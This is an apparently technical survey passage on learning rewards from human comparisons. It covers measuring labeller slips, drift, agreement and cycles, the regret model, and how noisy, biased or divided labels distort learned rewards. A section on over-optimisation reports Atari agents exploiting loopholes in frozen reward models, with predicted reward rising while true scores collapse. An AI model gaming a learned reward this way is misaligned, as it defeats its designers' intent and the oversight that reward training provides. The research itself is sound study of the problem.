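Longer clips can also make a hard question easier. If one robot walks slightly better than another at every step, doubling the clip length doubles the reward gap. While the gap is small, each comparison then gives about four times as much information about the per-step difference, for twice the viewing time. The benefit shrinks once the gap is obvious or the clip is too long for people to follow.

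Another option is to tell people what to look for. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from demonstrations and identified which task features the demonstrations neglected, such as the distance between a coffee mug and a person. The method makes the robot completely uncertain about those features, so that information gain selects pairs that differ in them. In simulation, this scored 13% higher than ordinary information gain after five questions.

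In a study with 12 people, Merker and colleagues also had the robot name the neglected feature before asking its questions. These explanations made the questions easier to answer and improved the learned reward, and they helped more when combined with the targeted questions. The researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot names the wrong one.

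An explanation can lead someone to look only at the distance to the person, so their answers no longer show how they would trade that distance off against keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, the learned reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features. Merker and colleagues suggest broadening the instructions as the robot learns.

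People can also make up the comparisons themselves, so they avoid questions they can't answer. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, note that the limit of one bit per answer applies only when the robot chooses the question without knowing the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the goal can pick a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which provides two bits. In simulation, a perfect teacher needed about half as many comparisons as a robot asking its own questions.

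However, the teacher has to know what the robot has already learned. When four simulated teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, part of the advantage disappeared. Mirenzi and Admoni recovered some of it by having the robot show each teacher a pair that corrected the teacher's beliefs about what the robot knew. In a study with 101 people, who arranged a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, these corrections slightly improved the final result. The participants also did rounds in which the robot chose the questions, but the paper does not analyse them, so its evidence that teaching works better than answering comes only from simulation.

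## Measuring inconsistency in human comparisons

Even when people can answer a question, they may give a different answer the next time or disagree with each other. A single error rate combines several problems that have different causes and need different tests.

| Kind of inconsistency | Test |
|---|---|
| Slips | Ask about the same pair twice, and include pairs with an obvious answer |
| Errors on similar clips | Sort the answers by reward gap and compare accuracy |
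| Disagreement between people | Have several people label the same pairs |
| Drift over a session | Repeat early pairs near the end |
| Cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | Ask about all three pairs in a set of three clips |

### Asking the same question twice

*FARPLS* (2024) tested interfaces for comparing videos of a robot arm moving cans. Each of 42 people labelled 105 different pairs, plus 10 repeats that they weren't told about. Half used a plain interface with two videos side by side. The others could also jump to key moments, saw unusual measurements such as a very long path, and got messages about their consistency. People gave the same answer to a repeated pair 79% of the time with the plain interface and 89% with the other.

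If labellers compare the same two clips twice and err independently each time with probability ε, they give the same answer both times with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². A consistency of 79% then corresponds to an error rate of 12%, and 89% to 6%. These figures are rough, because the labellers could also call a tie and might have remembered some earlier answers.

Ten repeats are too few to identify careless individuals. If everyone using the plain interface had a true consistency of 79%, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, close to the 15 observed. Asking people how confident they are may not help either. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two groups, although a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

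Repeating questions also can't separate slips from hard questions. When the reward gap is 2, an attentive labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model picks the better clip 88% of the time, and so gives the same answer twice only 79% of the time. To measure slips alone, researchers need pairs that everyone would find easy, such as a robot walking and a robot lying on its back. Wrong answers to these come from pressing the wrong key, misreading the question or not looking.

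### Errors on similar clips

When researchers know the true reward, they can group the answers by the difference in reward between the two clips and check how often people pick the better clip in each group. *CLARIFY*'s labellers were less accurate when this gap was smaller. Accidental wrong answers, or slips, would lower accuracy equally at every gap, so the error rate on the widest gaps estimates the slip rate.

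Li and colleagues distinguish errors that depend on the reward gap between two trajectories from errors that depend on how similar the trajectories are. A fast, stumbling walk and a slow, steady one may earn the same reward but look very different, while a gripper that just catches a handle and one that just misses it look almost identical but earn very different rewards. Sorting the answers by both similarity and reward gap shows which of the two makes a task hard. If the true reward is unknown, the share of other people's votes for the winning clip can be used in place of the reward gap.

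### Disagreement between people

Researchers can measure disagreement only if several people label the same pairs, but in many datasets only one person labels each pair. For *AlignDiff* (2023), every annotator had labelled different videos, so the researchers brought back three of them to label the same 100 pairs. They counted a pair as agreed when all three gave the same answer, and excluded answers of "equivalent performance". Agreement was relatively low on how human the movement looked, a more abstract attribute than speed or height.

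Raw agreement is hard to interpret because people sometimes agree by chance. Three people who guess at random between two clips all give the same answer a quarter of the time. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this. In the example below, five people each label four pairs.

| Pair | Prefer first | Prefer second | Tie | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
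| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Share of all answers | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | Average 0.6 |

Five people form ten possible twosomes. On pair 2, the four who prefer the second clip form six twosomes that agree, so the agreement is 0.6. The average over the four pairs is also 0.6. If people answered at random but kept the overall shares in the bottom row, two of them would agree with probability 0.40² + 0.45² + 0.15² = 0.385. Kappa is the agreement above this level, divided by the most there could be:

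κ = (0.6 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385) = 0.35.

Metcalf and colleagues interpret kappa using Landis and Koch's scale, but any such scale can mislead because kappa depends on the questions as well as the people. If there are only two answers, both equally common, and each person picks the better clip with probability p, kappa is (2p − 1)². Attentive people comparing clips with a reward gap of 1 have p = 0.73 and a kappa of 0.21, the same kappa as careless people who get 27% of even the most obvious pairs wrong. Replacing the labellers would help in the second case but not the first, and only a check on obvious pairs can distinguish the two cases.

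Kappa also drops when one answer dominates. If 90% of answers are ties, as might happen with clips of an untrained robot, and the rest are evenly split, two people would agree 81.5% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 85% of the time, kappa is only 0.19.

Asking people to judge the same pair twice helps to explain why they disagree with each other. If everyone uses the same standard and makes independent errors, two people should agree about as often as one person repeats their own earlier answer. If people repeat 80% of their own answers but agree with each other on only 60% of the same pairs, they probably use different standards.

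### Drift over a session

Psychological research cited by Kaufmann and colleagues suggests that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than report existing ones. *FARPLS* offers some evidence of this. People who used the plain interface gave an average rating of 3.9, on a scale from 1 to 7, to the statement that their criteria could cover all the new situations in later videos. Someone who has to extend their criteria halfway through may judge the first pairs differently if they see them again.

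To detect drift, researchers can repeat some early pairs after a few minutes and others at the end of the session. Slips should cause the same number of changed answers after both delays, while drift causes more after the longer one. However, people may also change fewer answers after the shorter delay because they remember more of them.

Fatigue could also cause more changed answers at the end, so researchers should show some pairs twice within the last few minutes. A tired labeller will answer these inconsistently, while one whose standard has shifted will give the same answer both times.

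The direction of the changes is also informative. Suppose 15 answers change on pairs that show one cautious clip and one bold clip, 12 towards the bold clip and 3 towards the cautious one. A shift in standards is the likely reason, since random slips would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

Answer times are less useful for measuring inconsistency. *FARPLS* found that people spent less time on each pair as the session went on, and attributed this to growing familiarity with the task. But people who had stopped paying attention would also speed up.

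### Cycles

No reward can reproduce a cycle, as the Hopper example showed. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a general condition for consistency. Let ν(A, B) be the strength of the preference for A over B, with a negative value if B is preferred. The preferences among three items are consistent if

ν(A, B) + ν(B, C) + ν(C, A) = 0.

If the log-odds are 1 for A over B, B over C and C over A, their sum is 3 and the preferences form a cycle. The sum can also differ from zero without a cycle. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 1 for A over C, the order is clear, but the last value would have to be 2 for the sum to be zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that no reward can fit the preferences exactly unless the sum is zero. Counting cycles therefore misses some inconsistencies,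 but measuring the sum requires many answers to each pair.

Slips alone also produce cycles. Suppose a labeller ranks A above B above C but reverses each answer independently with probability ε. The three answers then form a cycle with probability ε(1 − ε), which is 9% when ε is 10%. A labeller who guesses every answer produces a cycle 25% of the time. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a score gap of 1 between A and B and between B and C, produces one 13% of the time.

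Researchers can check whether a cycle is real by asking the three questions again. With a flip rate of 10%, a labeller who has a true ranking but produced a cycle by accident will repeat it only about 7% of the time. If the cycle reflects how the labeller judges the clips, as with Hopper's ranked priorities, it will reappear 73% of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* instead handles weak evidence by giving less weight to cycles in which people are almost evenly split on one of the pairs.

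All three answers should come from the same person. Suppose one person ranks the clips A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. A cycle in majority labels may therefore show only that people disagree.

Ordinary datasets rarely contain enough complete triples, in which all three pairs were compared, to count. If an algorithm picks 700 random pairs from 1,000 segments, the expected number of complete triples is about 0.5. *FARPLS* used only 30 trajectories, so 105 random pairs would contain about 57.

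### Disagreeing with a script is not the same as being wrong

Researchers often estimate human error by counting the labels that contradict the true reward. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this for two datasets in which a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen. In one dataset, 60% of the human labels contradicted the reward, and in the other, 55% did. They call the labels exceptionally noisy and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance.

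Carelessness can't easily explain these figures. People who guessed without looking at the clips would contradict the reward about 50% of the time, and with 500 labels, their disagreement would reach 60% less than once in 100,000 tries. A rate above 50% suggests that people judged by a standard that often opposes the task reward, or that someone recorded the labels the wrong way round. Labels that contradict the reward 60% of the time contain more information about it than random ones, since reversing them all would make 60% agree with the reward.

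Yuan and colleagues collected crowd labels for pen datasets with the same names, though possibly not the same labels. Agents trained with the IQL algorithm and a transformer reward model scored 66 with crowd labels and 64 with scripted labels on the first dataset, and 62 and 65 on the second. If most of the crowd labels had been wrong, the difference might have been larger. This evidence is weak, however, because an agent that learns from recordings can score fairly well by imitating them, even with a poor reward.

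Suppose people's own standard and the script's favour different clips on 25% of pairs, and people slip on 5% of all pairs. They contradict the script when they follow their own standard where the two standards differ, or slip where the standards agree, so the disagreement rate is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 27.5%. Calling this the error rate would overstate their mistakes more than fivefold. Researchers who have measured the slip rate separately can use the same equation to estimate how often the two standards differ.

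People may also overlook a factor that the script counts. In *FARPLS*, 18 of the 21 people with the plain interface had not considered the robot's power use, and 14 had not considered the force of its contact with objects. Someone who always ignores force will give the same answer every time and agree with others who ignore it, so neither repeated comparisons nor kappa will reveal the omission.

### Judging by what could have happened

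People's comparisons may also disagree with the task reward because people don't add up rewards at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

Let V(s) be the most reward the agent could still collect from state s if it acted perfectly. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

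regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)).

The first term is the reward the agent could have earned from the start of the segment. The part in brackets is the reward it earned during the segment plus what it can still earn afterwards. Perfect behaviour has a regret of zero, and every mistake adds to it. The regret model keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces each segment's summed reward with its negative regret.

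In Knox and colleagues' main example, an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Suppose two clips both start four steps from the goal and last two steps. In one the agent walks towards the goal, and in the other it walks away.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −2 |
| V(start) | −4 | −4 |
| V(end) | −2 | −6 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

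The two clips have equal summed rewards, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose the agent walking towards the goal, as most viewers surely would. In another of the paper's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the scrape is the only event in either clip that lowers the reward.

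The difference matters most for short clips cut from the middle of a run, the kind usually compared. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two models make the same predictions if both segments start in the same state, continue to the end of the task and involve no chance.

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game to test the models on human preferences. A van moved around a 10-by-10 grid, earning 50 points for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. It also lost a point or two with each move, depending on the road surface, and some cells contained coins or roadblocks. Participants learned the rules with dollar amounts in place of points, played the game and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task and excluded "can't tell" answers, which left 1,812 preferences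 from 50 people.

The regret model predicted new answers best, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer people gave. The regret model still left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People significantly favoured clips in which the van's position improved, with a correlation of about 0.3. If they had only added up rewards, the change in position should not have affected their choices.

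The regret model also needed fewer preferences to learn from. With roughly 18 to 90, it produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model, and with about 180 or more, both models always did. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the summed-reward model, so the comparison was not biased against it.

These results show that people consider where a clip leads, but they don't establish that people judge clips exactly by regret. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, a model based on the change in expected return also fits human preferences better than summed reward does. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is reasonable for a small grid but less so for a robot with many joints.

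### What people believe about the agent

People may also judge a clip by what they expect the agent to do next, which may not be the best possible behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to swerve will prefer the inland road.

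To test whether such beliefs affect preferences, the researchers divided people into three groups. One group watched a car in a driving simulator obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one was faster and left less room for error. In one pair, for instance, the car either overtook a slow vehicle or stayed behind it.

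Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of these to get three groups of 46. For each person, they averaged only the answers that person was extremely confident about. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the safe driving did (p = 0.015).

The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This statistic compares every person in one group with every person in the other. Ignoring ties, the person who had seen the crashes gave the more cautious average in about 65% of these comparisons.

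Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the study doesn't show which video changed people's answers, or whether both did. Using only extremely confident answers may also have distorted the effect, since a video that lowers someone's trust in the car could make them less confident. The attention checks came after the videos and required people to strongly prefer good driving, so the videos could have affected who passed.

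Watching a crash might also make people think about safety without changing what they believe about the car. GPT-4 rated descriptions of the car's abilities as more negative when they came from people who had seen the crashes. This supports the explanation that the crashes changed people's beliefs, but doesn't rule out the explanation that they made people think about safety.

The paper's simulations, on a small grid with cliffs, varied how often an agent moved at random and how often a scripted labeller assumed it would. Accurate assumptions gave the best results for three of the four agents. But for the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, assuming perfect control gave a better result than the accurate assumption (3.11 compared with 1.47), so telling labellers about an agent's limits may not always help.

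Researchers can test whether labellers have a mistaken belief about what the agent can currently do by showing a random half of them, then comparing the two halves' answers to the same pairs. Repeating questions wouldn't reveal such a belief, because people would give the same answers for as long as they held it.

### An audit for a new dataset

Twenty labellers who each answer 75 extra questions can provide enough data for all the main checks. The margins in the table assume independent answers, so the true margins are somewhat wider.

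| Check | Questions per person | Total | What this can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious pairs | 10 | 200 | A slip rate of 5%, to within 3 percentage points |
| Early pairs, repeated after a few minutes | 10 | 200 | Consistency, to within 6 points |
| Other early pairs, repeated at the end | 10 | 200 | A drop in consistency of about 11 points |
| Shared pairs, each labelled by five people | 25 | 500 answers to 100 pairs | Kappa, to within about 0.1 |
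| Triples, each labelled by one person | 15 | 300 answers to 100 triples | More than 15 cycles, when a slip rate of 10% would produce about 9 |
| Pairs with equal summed reward but different endings | 5 | 100 | A preference for the better ending of 64% or more |

The audit takes each person five minutes at four seconds per answer, or 15 minutes at about 12 seconds per answer, the pace of *FARPLS*'s plain interface. Researchers should swap the left and right clips when they repeat a pair, to catch people who always press the same key. They also need to record who gave each answer and when, because they cannot run most of these checks on a file of majority labels.

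The analysis should start with the obvious pairs. Someone who guesses will get at least three of ten wrong 95% of the time, compared with 1% for someone who slips on 5% of answers. If people get the obvious pairs right but often change their answers to the others, the clips are probably too close, and the researchers should choose different pairs or make the clips longer. If people are consistent but disagree with each other, the instructions may need to rank the priorities. The same person should answer the comparisons in any cycle a second time, which adds about 30 questions for ten cycles.

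The last check in the table requires a known reward. Without one, researchers can choose pairs by eye, pairing a clip that goes well but ends in trouble with one that goes badly but ends safely. If most people prefer the safe ending, a reward model that only adds up what happened within each clip will learn the wrong rewards from their answers, even if those answers are consistent.

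## What wrong and inconsistent labels do to the learned reward

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors mostly make the reward model underestimate large differences in reward. If people consistently misjudge the same thing, the reward model can learn the opposite of the truth about it, and collecting more labels doesn't help.

### Random flips

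Suppose a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model would prefer segment 1 with probability P, but slips of the finger reverse each answer with probability ε, the flip rate. A label then favours segment 1 either because the labeller preferred it and did not slip, or because the labeller preferred segment 2 and slipped. The probability of such a label is

Q = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P) = ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

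The standard loss makes no allowance for slips. If a pair has many labels and nothing else constrains its rewards, training settles on the gap that predicts the recorded share:

fitted gap = log(Q / (1 − Q)).

The table shows the result for a flip rate of 0.1.

| True gap | Intended share for segment 1 | Recorded share | Fitted gap | Fitted gap as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 | 78% |
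| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 2.05 | 51% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 2.18 | 36% |

No fitted reward gap can exceed log 9, or about 2.20, because at least a tenth of the labels go against even the best segment. Large gaps therefore shrink proportionally more than small ones. As with abstentions scored as ties, this can lead an agent that adds up rewards to choose two small improvements over a single one that is worth more than both together.

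As long as the flip rate is below one half, Q is above one half whenever P is, so the order within each pair is preserved. But a reward model has to fit all pairs with one set of rewards, and the compressed gaps don't add up. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's and B's is 2 higher than C's, the fitted gaps of 1.42 imply that A's is 2.83 higher than C's, while the labels that compare A with C directly imply 2.05, so the reward model has to compromise between them.

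*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the fitted rewards rank items by their average probability of winning against the others, given unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each item any value. Flipping each label with probability ε changes an average of w to ε + (1 − 2ε)w, which leaves the ranking unchanged if ε is below 1/2.

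If the pairs are not drawn evenly, the reward model can rank clips in the wrong order even with unlimited labels. Suppose people compare clip A only with clip D, whose true reward is 6 lower. They also compare B with C and C with D, and in each pair the second clip's true reward is 2 lower. The reward model places A 2.18 above D and B 2.83 above D, so it ranks B above A, although A's true reward is 2 higher. Algorithms that select pairs by disagreement or ease of answering do not draw them evenly.

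Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that training a policy on any correctly ordered reward improves it, provided the policy makes a single choice and is penalized for straying from its starting point. The guarantee does not extend to a robot that collects reward over many steps, because a correct ranking does not determine, for example, whether one large improvement is worth more than two small ones.

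### Why a few hundred labels may not be enough

Random errors cancel out only when many labels address the same question. With a 10% flip rate, a robot task with 700 labels has about 70 wrong ones, and most pairs have only one label.

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) use an example with three options to show how much harm one label can do. The first option has a true reward of 1 and the other two have 0. Labellers compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third option wins that one comparison with probability 0.27, even if the labeller makes no mistake. If the third option wins, the loss keeps falling as its fitted reward grows, so that reward goes to infinity and the policy chooses the third option. A flip rate of 10% raises the probability to 0.32. Collecting more labels removes this risk only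 if enough of them involve the third option.

Most clips are like the third option, since people see them only once or twice. A label on one clip also affects the reward the model predicts for similar clips, which limits the effect of wrong labels. If 50 clips show a stumble and 45 of their labels count against it, the five wrong labels have little effect, as long as the network treats the stumbles alike.

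A flexible network can also fit the five wrong labels one by one. At first, it learns what many labels have in common, because their gradients point the same way. Once it predicts the common pattern well, the wrong labels produce the largest gradients, because they are furthest from its predictions. If a clip in one of the wrongly labelled comparisons has an unusual detail, such as an odd knee angle, the network can fit the label by attaching reward to that detail. It has then memorised the mistake, and any later behaviour with the same detail gets the wrong reward.

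Nishimori and colleagues' experiment with images of handwritten digits probably shows this effect. The larger digit in each pair had the higher reward, and a network trained on 10,000 labelled pairs for 100 passes through the data. With the usual loss and no added label flips, it picked the larger digit in 90% of new pairs. This fell to 81% at a flip rate of 10%, 74% at 20% and 58% at 40%. Each pair of different digits had about 200 labels, so simply counting them should get most of the ranking right. The network must have fitted individual images instead.

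Even without memorisation, flips make labels less informative. At a flip rate of 10%, it takes 1.7 times as many labels to estimate a gap of 1 as precisely as without flips, and about nine times as many for a gap of 4. These figures assume that the algorithm knows the flip rate.

### Random mistakes on Atari and in language models

Ibarz and colleagues added random mistakes to scripted labels at a rate of 5–10%, the estimated error rate of their human labellers. Performance fell badly only in Montezuma's Revenge. The agents had demonstrations and the full schedule of 6,800 labels per game, of which 340 to 680 were wrong at this rate.

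Sparse rewards are a likely reason. In most pairs of clips from Montezuma's Revenge, neither clip scores a point, so only a small part of the 6,800 labels gives information about what earns reward, and few correct labels offset each wrong one. Private Eye has equally sparse rewards, but in the set-up used for the test, agents did badly at it even with perfect labels, so wrong labels could not lower their performance much.

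The mild results in the other games may not hold for a plain reward model. Ibarz and colleagues trained theirs on the assumption that 10% of answers are random, and their agent also learned from demonstrations, which did not depend on the labels. In *B-Pref*, which used neither the assumption nor demonstrations, flipping 10% of labels often hurt performance badly. Flipping labels also can't reproduce the effect of a labeller with different priorities, like the one who marked down every death in Montezuma's Revenge.

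Language models seem to tolerate random flips well. Nishimori and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train a small one on 20,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. On one dataset, a judge model preferred its answers to reference answers 84.5% of the time without flips and 79.6% of the time when 40% of the labels were flipped. On another, the figure fell from 60.3% to 55.5%. The model went through the comparisons only once, so it had less chance to memorise them. It had also already been trained on good answers, so the preference labels may have contributed little. The main results include no score from that earlier stage, which would show how much the labels added.

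### Errors that depend on the clip

Suppose leaning forward lowers a walking robot's true reward by 2 because it is about to fall, but also makes it look fast. When two clips differ only in the lean, a logistic preference model with a reward gap of 2 gives the upright robot 88% of the labels. If viewers mistake the lean for speed and reverse the label they would otherwise give 70% of the time, the upright robot's share drops to 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.35. The fitted gap is then log(0.35 / 0.65), or about −0.6, so the learned reward is higher for leaning than for staying upright.

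The learned sign becomes wrong as soon as people get the feature wrong more than half the time, whatever its true value. More labels make this mistake more certain, because the chance that a majority favours the upright robot by luck falls from about 5% with 20 labels on such pairs to a few in a million with 200.

As with the labeller who always misjudged one posture, a low overall error rate can hide the problem.

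Clip-dependent errors can also be milder than random ones. If people make mistakes only when two clips are nearly equal, the reward model gets the order of some close pairs wrong but correctly learns the large differences, which matter most to the agent.

Li and colleagues compared several kinds of error at the same overall rate, using scripted labels and five runs per setting. The table shows the agents' returns when labels were flipped at random, mostly on similar clips, or on the pairs for which the current reward model's predictions were least certain.

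| Task | Wrong labels | Random pairs | Similar clips | Uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 10% | 848 | 777 | 918 |
| | 30% | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| Cheetah | 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 |
| | 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 10% | 575 | 443 | 460 |
| | 30% | 313 | 214 | 195 |

Returns varied between runs, with standard deviations from about 65 to 270, so most of these differences are uncertain. The clearest difference is for Cheetah at 30%, where errors on uncertain pairs led to less than half the return that random errors did. The pairs affected by these errors change as the reward model changes, and are always those where it has the least evidence against a wrong label. On Walker at the same rate, though, both kinds of concentrated error did less harm than random errors. All the agents in the table used RIME, a method that tries to find and correct wrong labels, so a low return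 can mean either that the errors were harmful or that RIME failed to find them.

Li and colleagues also made the comparison suggested earlier, training agents either on a vision-language model's labels or on labels with the same number of random errors. On a pole-balancing task, a small model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly pairs of similar images. The agent's return was −201 with the model's labels and −2,237 with random errors. A larger model mislabelled 7% of pairs, and its labels led to a worse return than random errors did (−158 against −22). However, the larger model was tested in only one run. On a football task, agents failed with both the small model's labels and random errors.

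Some sets of human labels contain a group in which most labels are probably wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) sorted comparisons of chatbot answers by an estimate of how strong the preference was. The weakest fifth significantly reduced the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons, and reversing labels that this estimate identified improved it. If those labels had been random, reversing them would have made little difference.

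### Labellers with opposed standards

Pooled labels can mislead a reward model even when every labeller answers carefully. Suppose 60% of labellers value a fast walk 2 units above a steady one, and 40% value it 4 units below. The first group chooses the fast walk 88% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so 54% of all labels favour it. The reward model then fits a gap of 0.14, as if labellers were almost indifferent, although both groups have strong preferences. The average of the labellers' true gaps is −0.4, so the model favours the fast walk while the average opinion favours the steady one.

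How strongly a group prefers one clip hardly affects the learned reward, because a label records only which clip won. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, who badly need the information. When the reward model is trained on everyone's comparisons, the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

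Ranking by average wins is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. Under this rule, the order of two clips can also depend on which other clips people compare. Suppose 60% of labellers rank a fast walk above a steady walk and a steady walk above a shuffle, while 40% rank steady above shuffle and shuffle above fast. If people compare only the two walks, fast ranks first with 60% of the votes. If they also compare each walk with the shuffle, fast still averages 60%, but steady averages 70% because it wins 40% of the votes against fast and 100% against the shuffle. The reward model then ranks steady first, even though the labellers' preferences have not changed.

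Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average values if individuals' differences from the average are independent and equally spread for every item. Small personal quirks may come close to meeting these conditions, but a disagreement between two camps about speed does not. They also prove that, in general, no method can recover the order of average values from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

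The same results apply when one person's standard changes during a session, or when researchers combine labels collected with different instructions. In one dataset of chatbot answers, some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on these labels, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the prompts. The figure was 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

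Pooling the labels also hides disagreement between labellers. If 54% of labels favour one item over another, the labellers could be split into two opposed camps, or they could all be nearly indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that identifying the hidden types of labeller requires rankings of three or more items, not just comparisons of two.

### How training the policy enlarges the errors

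A reward model's errors may average out over all behaviour, but the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward. That prediction can be high because the behaviour is good or because the model overrates it.

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 kinds of behaviour, and that their true rewards and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward will score about 3.5 above the average. On average, half of that is true reward and half is error, so the model overestimates the reward of the agent's choice by about 1.8, even though its errors average zero over the whole set. With 10,000 kinds of behaviour, the overestimate grows to 2.7.

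In this example, a wider search still increases the true reward, from 1.8 to 2.7 above average. The outcome is worse if a few errors are very large. In Zhu and colleagues' example, the policy moves entirely to the worthless third option once the penalty for leaving its starting point is weak enough. This pattern of rising predicted reward and falling true reward is called *over-optimisation*. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found it in language models trained against single reward models when 25% of the labels were noisy.

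Ibarz and colleagues showed the effect on Atari by freezing the reward model from their most successful run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. These agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model kept learning alongside them, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agents found loopholes in the frozen models, and their predicted reward rose while their scores collapsed. The frozen models had apparently learned from scripted labels, so loopholes can arise without any labelling mistakes. Some came from imprecise timing, because a model that gives reward slightly too early or too late can reward an event that never happens.

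New comparisons can close such loopholes once the exploits appear in the clips being compared, as with the endless rallies in Pong. If an exploit's true reward is 2 lower than that of normal play, about 80% of new labels comparing the two will favor normal play, even with 10% of labels flipped. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. When labels kept arriving, performance sometimes dropped temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels.

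This correction works only if people recognise the exploit as bad. If viewers mistake a forward lean for speed, an agent that leans further will receive more labels that favour leaning. New comparisons correct errors caused by missing or randomly wrong labels, but reinforce misjudgements that the labellers share.

In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues analyze theoretically how to combine old and new labels. Their method starts with recorded, possibly biased comparisons from a rater of limited competence, then collects new ones by deliberate exploration. They prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one, averaged over the algorithm's prior, so the guarantee depends on that prior being realistic.

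### When the model of the labeller is wrong

All these errors depart from the Bradley–Terry model's assumption about how people answer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how accurate such an assumption has to be. They infer rewards from demonstrations of a person doing a task, so their results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

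Their first result is that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to a badly wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who behaves within that tolerance of the assumed model in every situation, but whose reward the algorithm infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, the proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which a real bias is unlikely to do.

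The second result is more hopeful. It gives the bound

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the person and the model,

where the reward is described by a set of parameters and the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Improving the model of the person then tightens the limit on the reward error. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward parameters change, and the proof requires it to be positive everywhere, for both the person and the model. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become attractive again as it rises further.

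Comparisons fit this condition poorly because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the reward gap grows. Its curvature is 0.25 at a gap of 0 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, which would make the bound about 100 times weaker. This matches the table of random flips, where changing the recorded share from 0.998 to 0.898 shrank a gap of 6 to 2.18. A labeller with a constant flip rate of 10% breaks the condition at gaps above about 1.1, because the chance of a wrong answer levels off as the gap grows.

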